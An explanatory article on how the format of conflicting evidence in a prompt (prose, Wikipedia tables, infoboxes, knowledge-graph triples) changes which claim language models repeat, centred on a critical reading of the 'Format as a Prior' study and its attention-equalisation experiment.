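# How the format of evidence (prose, tables, infoboxes, triples) changes which of two conflicting claims a language model accepts

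## The question, the four formats and what an unbiased model would do

A large language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from documents in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Those documents sometimes contradict each other. They may also differ in layout, or format, because facts about the same person appear in newspaper sentences, statistical tables, the fact panels beside Wikipedia articles and databases. Since 2025 a few research groups have tested whether format alone changes which of two contradictory claims a model repeats. Saying that a model "prefers" a format means only that its answers match the claims in that format more often than chance would explain.

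Take an invented engineer, Hanne Brekke, and a user who asks for her birthplace. One source in the prompt gives Bergen, in an ordinary sentence:

```
Hanne Brekke, a bridge engineer, was born in Bergen in 1931.
```

The other source gives Stavanger. It could be the same sentence with one word changed, but it could also be a table. In the markup behind Wikipedia's pages, a table looks like this:

```
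{| class="wikitable"
|+ Hanne Brekke
|-
! Name !! Birthplace !! Year of birth !! Occupation
|-
| Hanne Brekke || Stavanger || 1931 || Bridge engineer
|}
```

Or it could be an infobox, the list of field names and values at the side of a Wikipedia article:

```
{{Infobox person
| name = Hanne Brekke
| birth_place = Stavanger
| birth_year = 1931
| occupation = Bridge engineer
}}
```

Or it could be a set of triples. A triple is one fact in the form (subject, predicate, object), and triples are the unit of a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things:

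```
(Hanne Brekke, birth_place, Stavanger)
(Hanne Brekke, birth_year, 1931)
(Hanne Brekke, occupation, bridge engineer)
```

The model receives only the raw text, including pipes, braces and exclamation marks, rather than the ruled grid with bold headings that a visitor to Wikipedia sees. *Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same four formats against each other and also uses Wikipedia's markup for its tables and infoboxes.

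### Turning a table into a string

Language models take one-dimensional input, so a two-dimensional table must first be serialized, or converted to a string. Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) note in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* that serialization often loses structure. LaTeX can preserve a heading that spans several columns because it has a command for it, but other serializations may lose the link between the heading and the columns below it.

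Even in the small Brekke table, serialization moves "Birthplace" far from "Stavanger". In the grid, the heading is directly above the value, but in the string only their positions link them, as the second heading and the second cell. The infobox puts the field name right next to the value. The triples do too, but they also repeat Brekke's name on every line, so it occurs three times there, twice in the table and once in the sentence. The blocks therefore differ in length and repetition as well as layout, and an experimenter has to account for those differences before attributing a changed answer to format.

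The same format can also be written in different ways. Wu and colleagues list HTML, Markdown, LaTeX, JSON and key-value pairs as common ways to write a table. *RAG-based Question Answering over Heterogeneous Data and Text* (Christmann and Weikum, 2024) represents one row of a basketball table as "Wang Zhizhi / NBA Career / Season: 2000-2001, Team: Dallas", which looks more like an infobox than a grid. Two papers that report on "tables" may therefore have given their models quite different strings.

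### How several formats reach one prompt

Evidence usually reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents or records that seem relevant to a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's parametric memory (what training has stored in its parameters) with a searchable store outside the model. An operator can update the system's information by replacing the store, without retraining the model.

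The store in this scheme can hold more than prose. *Conversational Question Answering on Heterogeneous Sources* (2022) describes a system that pools database facts, single sentences, tables and infoboxes and turns them all into lines of text. Quasar, a later system by Christmann and Weikum, first breaks the question into cues, such as the type of answer, the entities and the time. It then searches the knowledge graph Wikidata, the text of English Wikipedia, and the tables in Wikipedia articles, including infoboxes. It writes every hit as a string and keeps the 1,000 that score best on a keyword measure, which by default treats all hits the same whatever their source. Further ranking models cut these to 100 and then to about 30, which go into a single prompt for a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

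The model can thus receive a sentence, a table row and a few triples together, and no stage of the pipeline is designed to reconcile them. Christmann and Weikum expect them to disagree sometimes. They write that a system asked which Chinese player has the most NBA matches often faces "divergent statements" in text and has to look at more evidence.

Wikipedia alone supplies plenty of evidence in mixed formats. For the fact-checking dataset *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) had annotators check 87,026 claims against Wikipedia's sentences and table cells, counting infoboxes as tables. Of the sets of evidence, 34,963 consist of sentences only, 28,760 consist of table material only, and 24,667 combine the two, so a system limited to one format would miss a lot. These proportions don't show how often tables matter to ordinary readers, because the people who wrote the claims were given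 two tables to work from for every passage of text.

### Conflict between sources, and conflict with memory

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, distinguish conflicts among pieces of evidence in the prompt from conflicts between the prompt and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. They add a third kind, in which the stored knowledge is itself inconsistent and rephrasing a question changes the answer. The Brekke case is of the first kind, a conflict between sources. Outside the laboratory, such conflicts usually arise from misinformation and outdated documents.

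The distinction matters for experiments on format because the two kinds of conflict can produce the same answer. Suppose the subject is Marie Curie instead of Brekke, and the prompt contains a sentence that gives her birthplace as Warsaw and a table that gives it as Paris. A model that answers "Warsaw" may have followed the sentence because it is prose, or it may have ignored both sources and repeated what it learned in training. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing their subjects or by discarding every question the model can answer without the sources.

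Neither step removes every prior bias. Even with no training data about Hanne Brekke, a model might still favor Bergen because it is the larger city and a more likely guess for someone with a Norwegian name. A single prompt can't separate that bias from a preference for prose.

### What counts as the same evidence

To test format alone, an experimenter needs two versions of the same evidence, which can be "the same" in a strict or a loose sense. P(x) denotes the set of propositions that evidence x contains, and k denotes the claim at issue.

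- Strict equivalence: P(x) = P(y). Both versions contain the same propositions, no more and no fewer.
- Loose equivalence: k is in P(x) and in P(y). The key claim survives the conversion, and the rest may shrink or disappear.

The four Brekke blocks each give a birthplace, a year of birth and an occupation, so they would be strictly equivalent if they all named the same city.

Researchers who build programs that write sentences from database records already have a check for the strict version. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, require that a text contain "all and only facts supported by the input data". They use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Checking whether the sentences follow from the record detects anything the program added, and checking whether the record follows from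 the sentences detects anything it left out.

The main conversions in *Format as a Prior* meet only the loose standard. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn prose into the other formats. They told it to center each version on one named claim and add nothing that the source doesn't support. They asked for all the factual relationships in the text when it wrote triples, but only a concise summary of the key facts when it wrote an infobox. In the worked example in their instructions, the source text gives the year, director, studio and running time of the film *Grave of the Fireflies*. The triples keep all four facts, the table drops the year, and the infobox drops the year and the running time.

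The gap is far wider for longer texts. In one example, the source is a scene of about 300 words in the style of a novel, in which the politician Marie-France de Rose walks through a council building in Barcelona, talks to an intern and reads a message on her phone. The table made from it has one row, with cells for her name, position, location and responsibilities. Another source text is a mock news report that ends with the statement that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports the claim" about her office. The ten triples made from it do not include that statement.

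Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 600 conversions by hand and found that 592 preserved the key factual content without invention or distortion. This is good evidence of loose equivalence, but it doesn't establish strict equivalence, because a four-cell table can pass the check while leaving out most of the scene the prose describes. If a model then accepts the prose version's claim, the cause may be the layout, the extra detail, or the sentence that supports the claim.

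Loose equivalence can still be useful, because real tables and infoboxes leave things out. Someone who wants to know what happens when a company replaces its written reports with database records should probably test the loose version. But the result then reflects the whole conversion, including the omissions, and can't be credited to format alone.

### The indifference test

The standard for an unbiased model has a precedent in the study of human decisions. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, calls it the principle of invariance, which holds that a person should prefer the same option however the choice is described. People often violate it. In one experiment the paper describes, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the outcomes were given as the number of patients who survive, 18% chose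 radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were given as the number who die. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients.

Applied to evidence in a prompt, the principle becomes an indifference test. If two sources differ only in format, swapping their formats should not change the model's answer. Running this test for Brekke takes two prompts.

| Pattern of answers | Bergen in prose, Stavanger in a table | Stavanger in prose, Bergen in a table |
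|---|---|---|
| Follows one claim | Bergen | Bergen |
| Follows the prose | Bergen | Stavanger |
| Follows the table | Stavanger | Bergen |
| Reports both claims | Both | Both |

A model passes if it accepts the same claim whatever the format, or reports both claims each time. The test doesn't measure whether the answer is true. A model that favours Bergen because Bergen is the larger city passes, and so does one that picks the wrong city twice, since neither changes its answer with the format.

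The order of the sources also has to be swapped. If the prose comes first in both prompts, a model that always repeats the first source will look as if it followed the prose. Counterbalancing tests each item with the claims swapped between formats and the formats swapped between positions, so that the effects of claim and position cancel. Two ways of assigning the claims to the formats and two orders make four prompts per item.

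Many experiments report averages instead of results for single items. If every pair of claims appears twice, with the formats swapped the second time, a model that is unaffected by format and always picks one of the claims will follow the prose in exactly half of its answers, because it picks the same claim both times and that claim is in prose once. But an average of one half doesn't show that a model is unaffected by format. A model that followed prose on questions about people and tables on questions about prices could also average one half while failing the test on nearly every item.

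The test depends on the evidence being equivalent in each format. If it is only loosely equivalent, swapping the formats also changes which claim has the 300 words of detail and which has the four cells. A model that gives weight to detail would then fail the test even if layout had no effect on it. The test also sets aside the possibility that format is a fair clue to a claim's source and reliability.

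### Choosing, reporting both, and misreading

Liu and colleagues sorted answers by whether they support one claim, support the other, or present both. Their automatic judge, again GPT-4o-mini, could also label an answer "neither", but they report that no answer fell outside the main categories.

A misreading can go undetected in those categories. If Brekke's row is one of sixty in a table of engineers, a model might read the next row by mistake and give another engineer's birthplace. That answer matches neither claim, so the experimenter will notice the error. But a model that fails to find the right cell may instead use the sentence, which is easy to read, and answer "Bergen". That answer is scored the same as a preference for prose.

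Such failures can be large. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three instruction-tuned models synthetic tables of 256 cells with no conflicting source. Each table appeared either row by row, or column by column with every heading next to its values. The models had to find the row with a given value in one column and return the value in another column of that row. The row-by-row version led by 42 to 54 percentage points on tall tables of 64 rows and 4 columns, while the column-by-column version led by 35 to 59 points on wide tables of 4 rows and 64 columns. The cells were the same in both versions, so the gaps came from the serialization. The de Rose table has only one row, which leaves much less room for this kind of error, but the risk would be greater in a retrieval system that passes along whole tables.

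Earlier work on which evidence convinces language models did not vary the format. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) paired web paragraphs for and against contentious claims, such as a link between aspartame and cancer, and recorded which side five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, supported in their answers. Relevance to the question affected the answers much more than style did. Adding scientific references had little effect or a negative one, while adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question made models more likely to side with a paragraph. But the study used only the raw text of each page, and left metadata, visual content and other forms of information to later research. Liu and colleagues varied the format and found that it affects which claim a model accepts.

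## Converting the same evidence into different formats

In the main experiment of *Format as a Prior*, Liu and colleagues gave ten language models pairs of contradictory claims, with the evidence for each claim in a different format, and counted how often the answers supported each claim. They released the paper in August 2025 and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They included the raw counts, so readers can check the paper's summary of the results.

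### The claims and their evidence

The contradictions come from a public benchmark called ConflictBank. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, started with 2,863,205 facts from Wikidata, all of them about the 100 most frequent relations, such as "employer" or "award received". They turned each fact into a one-sentence claim and then swapped in a different object of the same type to make rival claims. One of their examples begins with the claim that Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award, and it has three counterclaims:

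- Misinformation: Anne Hathaway received a Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction.
- Temporal: Anne Hathaway received a Hugo Award on April 20, 2033.
- Semantic: Anne Hathaway received a Hugo Award, but this Anne Hathaway is an American writer who shares the actress's name.

Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the evidence for every claim, true or false, in the style of a news report, a Wikipedia entry or a book. It was instructed to make the material persuasive. News reports supporting a true claim had to include quotes from credible sources and data that "validate the statement", while those supporting misinformation had to include fictional interviews, events and data. These instructions explain why the mock news report about Marie-France de Rose ends by describing its own evidence as overwhelming.

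Su and colleagues then discarded refusals, evidence that a trained classifier labeled as not supporting its claim, and pairs that a second classifier labeled as compatible. This left 553,117 questions, each with one piece of evidence for the original claim and one for each counterclaim. In a human check of 200 examples, only one was ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues drew 4,000 of these questions at random. They paired each question's original claim with each of its three counterclaims, which produced 12,000 contradiction pairs, 4,000 of each kind.

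### From one format to four

For each pair, they chose two different formats at random. GPT-4o-mini then converted the evidence into those formats, leaving the text unchanged if the chosen format was prose. Many of these facts therefore started and ended as triples. Llama expanded the original Wikidata triples into several hundred words of prose, and GPT-4o-mini condensed some of that prose back into triples.

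The hand check of 600 conversions, 5% of the number of pairs, also covered syntax, and 596 passed.

The four formats make six possible pairings, with roughly 2,000 contradictions in each. Each contradiction thus appeared in only one pairing, and no second prompt swapped the formats of its two claims. The experiment relies on random assignment instead of counterbalancing, so a model's leanings toward particular claims should cancel out across 2,000 items. But the data can't identify which items would fail the indifference test.

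The order of the two sources was also random, a sensible precaution because studies disagree on which position models favor. Su and colleagues found that larger models tended to favor the later of two pieces of evidence, while Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found a consistent bias toward earlier evidence.

### Removing what the model already knows

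To keep the models' memory from affecting the results, Liu and colleagues first asked each model every question 16 times without any sources. They kept a question for a model only if none of that model's 16 answers gave the original claim.

Liu and colleagues took the idea for their filter from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which used a more thorough procedure. That study gave the model ten different prompts per question, each with four worked examples. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, where temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. This produced 160 sampled answers per question, plus ten more at temperature 0. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt with no examples, and they report a temperature of 0 for all their evaluations. If that setting also applied to the filter, their 16 attempts would have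 been nearly identical and would have provided little more information than one.

An imperfect filter probably doesn't explain the main result, though. Suppose a model answers from memory that Hathaway has an Emmy, regardless of the two sources. The Emmy claim is equally likely to be in either format, so answers from memory would match each format about half the time, which would make a real preference look smaller.

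### Scoring the answers

The judge received the question, the model's answer and the two claims, but not the sources, so the format of the sources could not bias its labels. The paper's main text describes averaging results from three judge models, while the appendix names only GPT-4o-mini and describes a majority vote over three passes. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 599 of 600 cases.

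Two measures summarize the labels. The format preference ratio (FPR) is the share of one-sided answers that follow the first-named format. The dual coverage rate (DCR) is the share of all answers that report both claims. For formats A and B:

```
FPR = (answers for A only) / (answers for A only + answers for B only)

DCR = (answers with both claims) / (all answers)
```

Of the 1,808 answers GPT-4o-mini gave from prose and a table, 971 followed the prose, 382 followed the table and 455 reported both claims.

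```
FPR, prose over table = 971 / (971 + 382) = 0.72

DCR = 455 / 1,808 = 25.2%
```

An FPR of 0.5 means no average preference. The FPR leaves out answers that report both claims, so it can be based on a small part of the data. When Gemma-2-27B was given infoboxes paired with tables, 918 of its 1,980 answers reported both claims, so the FPR for that pairing describes a little more than half of the answers.

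### Which format wins

The table gives the FPR of the first-named format for every model and pairing, computed from the raw counts.

| Model | Prose over table | Prose over infobox | Prose over triples | Triples over table | Triples over infobox | Infobox over table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
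| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
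| Mean | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

All ten models accept claims in prose more often than conflicting claims in tables or infoboxes. The smallest lead is over infoboxes in Gemma-2-27B, where prose gets a 0.64 share of the answers (1,048 to 592). Liu and colleagues test each share against 0.5 with a binomial test, which assumes that the answers are independent. The answers aren't quite independent, because up to three contradiction pairs have the same original claim, but leads this large would survive a test that accounted for this.

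The mean of 0.73 for prose over tables also implies a minimum share of items that fail the indifference test. If every answer is one-sided, the model follows the prose half the time on items that pass and at most 100% of the time on items that fail. At least 46% of the items must therefore fail to produce a mean of 0.73.

GPT-4o-mini made the conversions, took the test and judged the answers, so it could favor text that it wrote itself. Its preference for prose over tables is nevertheless about average among the ten models, and its preference for prose over infoboxes is the second strongest.

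The result for prose against triples is much closer. Triples lead in the four Qwen3 models and Gemma-2-27B, and prose leads in the other five. Over all ten models, 8,686 one-sided answers followed the triples and 8,424 followed the prose. The Qwen3 models followed the triples in 58% of their one-sided answers, while the other six models followed the prose in 54%, so a different mix of models could easily change the overall winner. Some of the individual results are also marginal. The answers aren't independent, and even if they were, Mistral-7B's lead for prose (994 answers to 905) would only just pass a conventional significance test.

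Liu and colleagues summarize the pattern as a hierarchy in which "semantically rich" formats, prose and triples, beat "visually structured" ones, infoboxes and tables. The two-tier division holds up well. The upper tier is ahead in all 40 comparisons (four cross-tier pairings for each of ten models), although Llama-3.1-8B's 829 answers for triples and 813 for tables are effectively a tie. The order within each tier is not consistent across models. Infoboxes lead tables in eight models, mostly by a small margin, while tables lead in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

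The label "semantically rich" is harder to justify because the experiment doesn't measure richness of meaning. It also doesn't hold the amount of information constant, since the conversion instructions favored fuller triples and shorter infoboxes. In the worked example about de Rose as a member of the European Parliament, the first two of the ten triples both state that she holds this position, and all ten include her name. Triples may therefore do well because they contain more facts or repeat the claim. In another test, where the researchers tried to give the prose and the triples identical entries, prose clearly led.

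Liu and colleagues suggest that format preferences come from an imbalance in training data, such as a model's greater exposure to ordinary text. That would fit prose's lead over tables. It fits the result for triples less well, because parenthesized triples nearly matched prose here even though they are surely far rarer in training data.

### Reporting both claims

A model that notices a contradiction could report both claims, but the models rarely did. Liu and colleagues give an average DCR across the six pairings of different formats that ranges from 3.01% for GLM-4-9B to 24.02% for Gemma-2-27B. For single pairings, the DCR ranges from 1.4% for GLM-4-9B on triples and tables to 46.4% for Gemma-2-27B on infoboxes and tables.

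In a control where both sources were prose, the DCR ranged from 11.3% to 43.8% and was higher than the mixed-format average in every model. The researchers conclude that mixing formats is enough by itself to make a model less likely to consider both sources. The infobox-table pairing is a useful check on that conclusion because it also mixes formats.

| Model | Mean of six mixed pairings | Infobox and table | Prose and prose |
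|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.1% | 36.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 16.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.3% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.0% | 19.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 31.2% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 24.0% | 46.4% | 43.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.0% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2% | 14.0% | 27.0% |

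In all ten models, pairing an infobox with a table gave the highest DCR of the six mixed pairings. Llama-3.1-8B reported both claims about as often for this pairing as for two prose sources, and both Gemma models did so more often. Qwen3-32B's rate was within four percentage points of its rate for two prose sources. In the other six models, the rate was 6 to 14 points lower than for two prose sources. A difference in format therefore doesn't always make a model less likely to report both claims, and when it does, the size of the drop depends heavily on which formats are paired.

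Infoboxes and tables are both short blocks of Wikipedia markup with a handful of values. A converted table and its source prose differ far more in length and detail. Perhaps models report both claims when the two sources are similar in these respects, and layout is only one part of that similarity. Favoring neither format doesn't seem to be enough, since the one-sided answers were split almost equally between prose and triples, but the DCR was only 10% in Qwen3-8B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

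One could reasonably defend the original conclusion by arguing that two prose sources may be the wrong comparison for an infobox and a table. In other tests by Liu and colleagues, where both sources had the same structured format, the DCR was generally between 28% and 53%. Compared with that range, even infoboxes and tables show some loss in most models. But this comparison still can't separate the effects of layout and content, because the converted infobox and table come from different texts and may not cover the same kinds of facts.

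The control is also flawed because the two conditions can't have covered exactly the same contradictions. If the filter had removed the same questions from both, each model would have equal totals in the two. Instead, Qwen3-8B has 11,524 answers for mixed formats and 10,225 for two prose sources, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 10,399 for mixed formats and 11,012 for two prose sources. However, a mismatch of about a tenth is unlikely to account for a DCR three times as high.

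A second set of counts is a bigger problem for the DCR. Liu and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B on the six mixed pairings as the baseline for an experiment on attention. This time it reported both claims in 29% of its answers on average, compared with 14% in the main results and 31% in its prose-only control. The paper lists two copies of the model, one at full precision and one compressed to 8-bit numbers, and a switch between them might explain the change. But the paper also lists two copies of Qwen3-8B, and that model's average hardly changed, from 9.2% to 8.5%.

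In the second Llama run, prose still led tables (0.66) and infoboxes (0.63), but it went from slightly ahead of triples to slightly behind. The lead of prose over tables and infoboxes therefore looks stable, while the estimates of how often models report both claims look sensitive to details of the setup.

### Contradictions that aren't contradictions

The DCR is also hard to interpret because many of the ConflictBank pairs can be true together. One of the de Rose sources in Liu and colleagues is a news report dated March 15, 2042, about her stepping down as a Barcelona provincial deputy after seven years. The evidence for the original claim describes her as a member of the European Parliament, elected in 2019. She could have held that office in 2019 and become a provincial deputy in 2035.

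The wording of the questions also allows some supposedly conflicting claims to both be correct. Su and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation, and the one for public office includes the phrase "currently or formerly hold", so a past position and a present one would both be correct answers. The semantic pairs have a similar problem, because they concern two people with the same name and the question doesn't specify which one. Even the claims in a misinformation pair can appear compatible. One question is "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?", and a person can win both an Emmy and a Hugo.

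In their own tests, Su and colleagues gave models two conflicting pieces of prose, first with the plain question and then with the relevant year or a description of the subject added to it. Among Llama-3-70B's answers that chose one of the two claims, the share following the original claim fell from 67.5% to 8.3% when the question included these details. Much of the apparent conflict was ambiguity in the question. The answer prompt in *Format as a Prior* adds no such details.

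In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reused ConflictBank's temporal items in a new dataset, treating them as claims that hold at different times. They added an explicit timestamp to each piece of evidence. Because a timestamp can change which answer is right, they had two people check every item. They also criticize earlier datasets, including ConflictBank, for swapping a name and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. This criticism fits how ConflictBank makes its claims, but it fits the evidence less well, since Llama wrote a new text for each claim.

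Because the formats were assigned at random, compatible pairs don't explain why models accept prose over tables, but they do change what a one-sided answer means. A model that names only de Rose's seat in the European Parliament may have given an incomplete answer without accepting a false claim. Conversion could also remove clues that distinguish the two claims. A reader of the 2042 news report can see that it comes from the future and may discount it. The infobox made from that report keeps the dates 2035 and 2042, but a table without them would look like a current record. A conversion that leaves out "American writer" removes the sign that there are two Anne Hathaways. Liu and colleagues break down the results by topic, and the preferences look similar across subjects. A breakdown by kind of conflict would be more useful here.

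### A request for short answers, and ten small models

The answer prompt tells the model to use the two sources and respond "concisely", with that word in bold. It doesn't mention that the sources may disagree or that more than one answer is acceptable. A model following this instruction would reasonably name only one city, office or award. Because the mixed and prose-only conditions use the same wording, it can't explain a difference between them, but it probably lowers the DCR in both. The 3% to 24% range shows how often these models point out a conflict without being asked to, when the prompt requests a short answer. A prompt that asked them to point out disagreements might produce very different numbers.

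Nine of the ten models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most ran in compressed 8-bit form. The tenth is GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen3 models date from spring 2025 and the rest from 2024. Liu and colleagues see no clear trend with size. The Qwen3 results support this for the main preference, prose over tables, which has an FPR of 0.72 at 8 billion parameters and 0.75 at 32 billion. But a fourfold range within one family is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

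Newer models still have trouble with contradictory sources. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered 61.5% of their misinformation items and 68.0% of their temporal ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 54.6% and 61.9%. They didn't vary the format of the evidence, so their results don't show whether these models would also follow prose over a table.

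## Measuring and equalising attention to the two sources

Liu and colleagues measured attention in three of their ten models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) because answer counts show which claim a model repeats but not how it arrives at that claim. They then altered the attention to see whether the answers would change.

Attention determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) when it produces the next one. The model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value, a vector stored for that token, by the token's weight and adds up the results. Every layer does this in several parallel "heads". A source's attention mass is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

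### Attention gaps and answers with both claims

Liu and colleagues first asked whether unequal attention goes with a lower DCR, the share of answers that report both claims. The rank correlation between the attention gap and the DCR was -0.31 in Llama, -0.37 in Mistral and -0.54 in Qwen. They call these correlations weak to moderate and conclude that format bias comes at least partly from skewed attention.

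That conclusion rests on very little data. Treating each format pairing as one data point, which gives six points per model, reproduces all three coefficients from the paper's averages. With six points, a coefficient would have to reach about -0.89 to pass a conventional significance test. The correlations also depend on a single pairing, infoboxes with tables, which has the smallest attention gap and the highest DCR in all three models. Without it, the coefficients become -0.20 in Qwen, +0.10 in Mistral and +0.20 in Llama.

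The gaps themselves are much more regular. This table gives the average attention to the first-named format minus the average attention to the second.

| Pairing | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infobox minus prose | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Table minus prose | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Triples minus prose | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Infobox minus triples | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
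| Table minus triples | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Infobox minus table | 0.01 | -0.07 | -0.02 |

Infoboxes and tables get the most attention, triples get less, and prose gets the least. This is nearly the reverse of the order in which the models accept claims.

### Why the preferred source might get less attention

Liu and colleagues report that when models pick one side, they favor the source that gets less attention in 82.35% of cases. This is probably a share of combinations of a model and a pair of formats, rather than of individual answers. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the format that gets less attention wins more of the one-sided answers. One of the four exceptions is nearly a tie, with Qwen giving infoboxes and tables almost equal attention and following them 824 and 787 times. Leaving out that combination gives 14 of 17, or 82.35%.

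Counting answers gives a less striking result. About 65% of the three models' one-sided answers follow the format that gets less attention on average in its pairing. Because this figure relies on averages for whole pairings, it can't show which source got less attention in any particular prompt.

Length could explain much of the pattern. Suppose a model puts a total attention weight of 0.02 on the words that state the claim, whether they are in a 50-token table or a 400-token story, and almost none on the rest. The average weight per token is then about eight times as high for the table. A short source can therefore have a higher average even if the model draws on both claims equally.

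But the figures may not be averages per token. The paper's main text describes the "mean attention mass" on each source, while the appendix describes the difference in total attention mass. A raw average per token can't produce gaps this large, since the average weight in a source of 50 tokens can't exceed 0.02. The figures could be totals averaged over heads and layers, which would reconcile the two descriptions. In that case, dilution would not explain why prose gets less attention, and the result would be more surprising. Or the researchers could have rescaled the averages per token, for example into shares of the two sources' combined average. That would fit both the size of the gaps and the advantage of short formats, but the paper doesn't mention any rescaling.

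Some of the attention that tables and infoboxes receive may also have nothing to do with their claims. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024), which uses attention to rank documents by relevance, found strong attention to meaningless tokens such as punctuation, and Wikipedia's markup for tables and infoboxes contains a lot of punctuation. The ranking method corrects for this by replacing the question with "N/A", measuring attention again and subtracting the result. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) tested the method on examples in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one, and found substantial length bias when the correction was left out. Liu and colleagues describe no such correction, so the gaps they report may partly reflect attention that tables receive whatever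 the question is.

### Giving both sources the same attention mass

A correlation can't show that attention affects the answers, so Liu and colleagues changed the attention weights directly. At each step of generation, they added up the weights on each source and rescaled them so that the two totals were equal:

```
m1 = sum of the weights on source 1
m2 = sum of the weights on source 2
m  = (m1 + m2) / 2

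new weight in source 1 = old weight × m / m1
new weight in source 2 = old weight × m / m2
all other weights stay the same
```

If the prose has an attention mass of 0.30 and the table has 0.10, equalising gives each 0.20. This cuts every weight in the prose by a third and doubles every weight in the table, so the tokens within each source keep their relative weights. The published formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

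Two sources can receive equal total attention but unequal attention per token. With 400 tokens of prose and 50 tokens of table, the table in this example starts with 2.7 times as much attention per token as the prose and ends with 8 times as much. If the gaps in the earlier analysis were averages per token, the intervention could have widened them. Liu and colleagues don't report the attention masses before rescaling, so it isn't clear whether the procedure usually moved attention toward the prose or the table.

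The intervention raised the DCR. When Qwen received a table and prose, it reported both claims in 159 of 1,870 answers before the intervention and 314 of 1,871 after it. The next table gives the average DCR over the six pairings and the format preference ratio (FPR) for prose over tables.

| Model | Mean DCR, before → after | FPR, prose over table, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5% → 13.9% | 0.70 → 0.73 |
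| Mistral-7B | 6.0% → 6.9% | 0.76 → 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% → 36.2% | 0.66 → 0.68 |

The DCR rose in all six pairings in every model, and Liu and colleagues report a significance level of about 0.016. That is 1 in 64, the lowest value a one-sided version of their test can give with six pairings. It shows that all six rose but doesn't measure by how much. In Mistral, the number of answers with both claims went from 54 to 57 for infoboxes and prose, and from 83 to 84 for infoboxes and triples. Mistral's two runs also contain slightly different numbers of answers, which could account for changes this small. Llama's second run has 503 more answers than its first, but 945 more that report both claims, so the extra answers can't explain the whole increase. Qwen's result is the most convincing because its two runs have nearly the same number of answers.

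The FPR changed little, and Liu and colleagues found no significant shift. But in 14 of the 18 combinations, the format that was already ahead took a slightly larger share of the one-sided answers. For Qwen with tables and prose, table-only answers fell from 507 to 419 and prose-only answers from 1,204 to 1,138. The table lost proportionally more, probably because many table-only answers turned into answers that report both claims. A stable FPR therefore doesn't mean that the intervention had no effect on the choice between sources.

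### What the intervention establishes

Only the attention weights changed, so the experiment is good evidence that they affect whether a model reports both claims, at least in Qwen and Llama. It is much weaker evidence that mixed formats lower the DCR because attention is unequal. After the intervention, Qwen's DCR was still less than half its rate for two prose sources in the main experiment, and Mistral's was about a quarter of its own prose-only rate. Llama's DCR was already close to its prose-only rate before the intervention.

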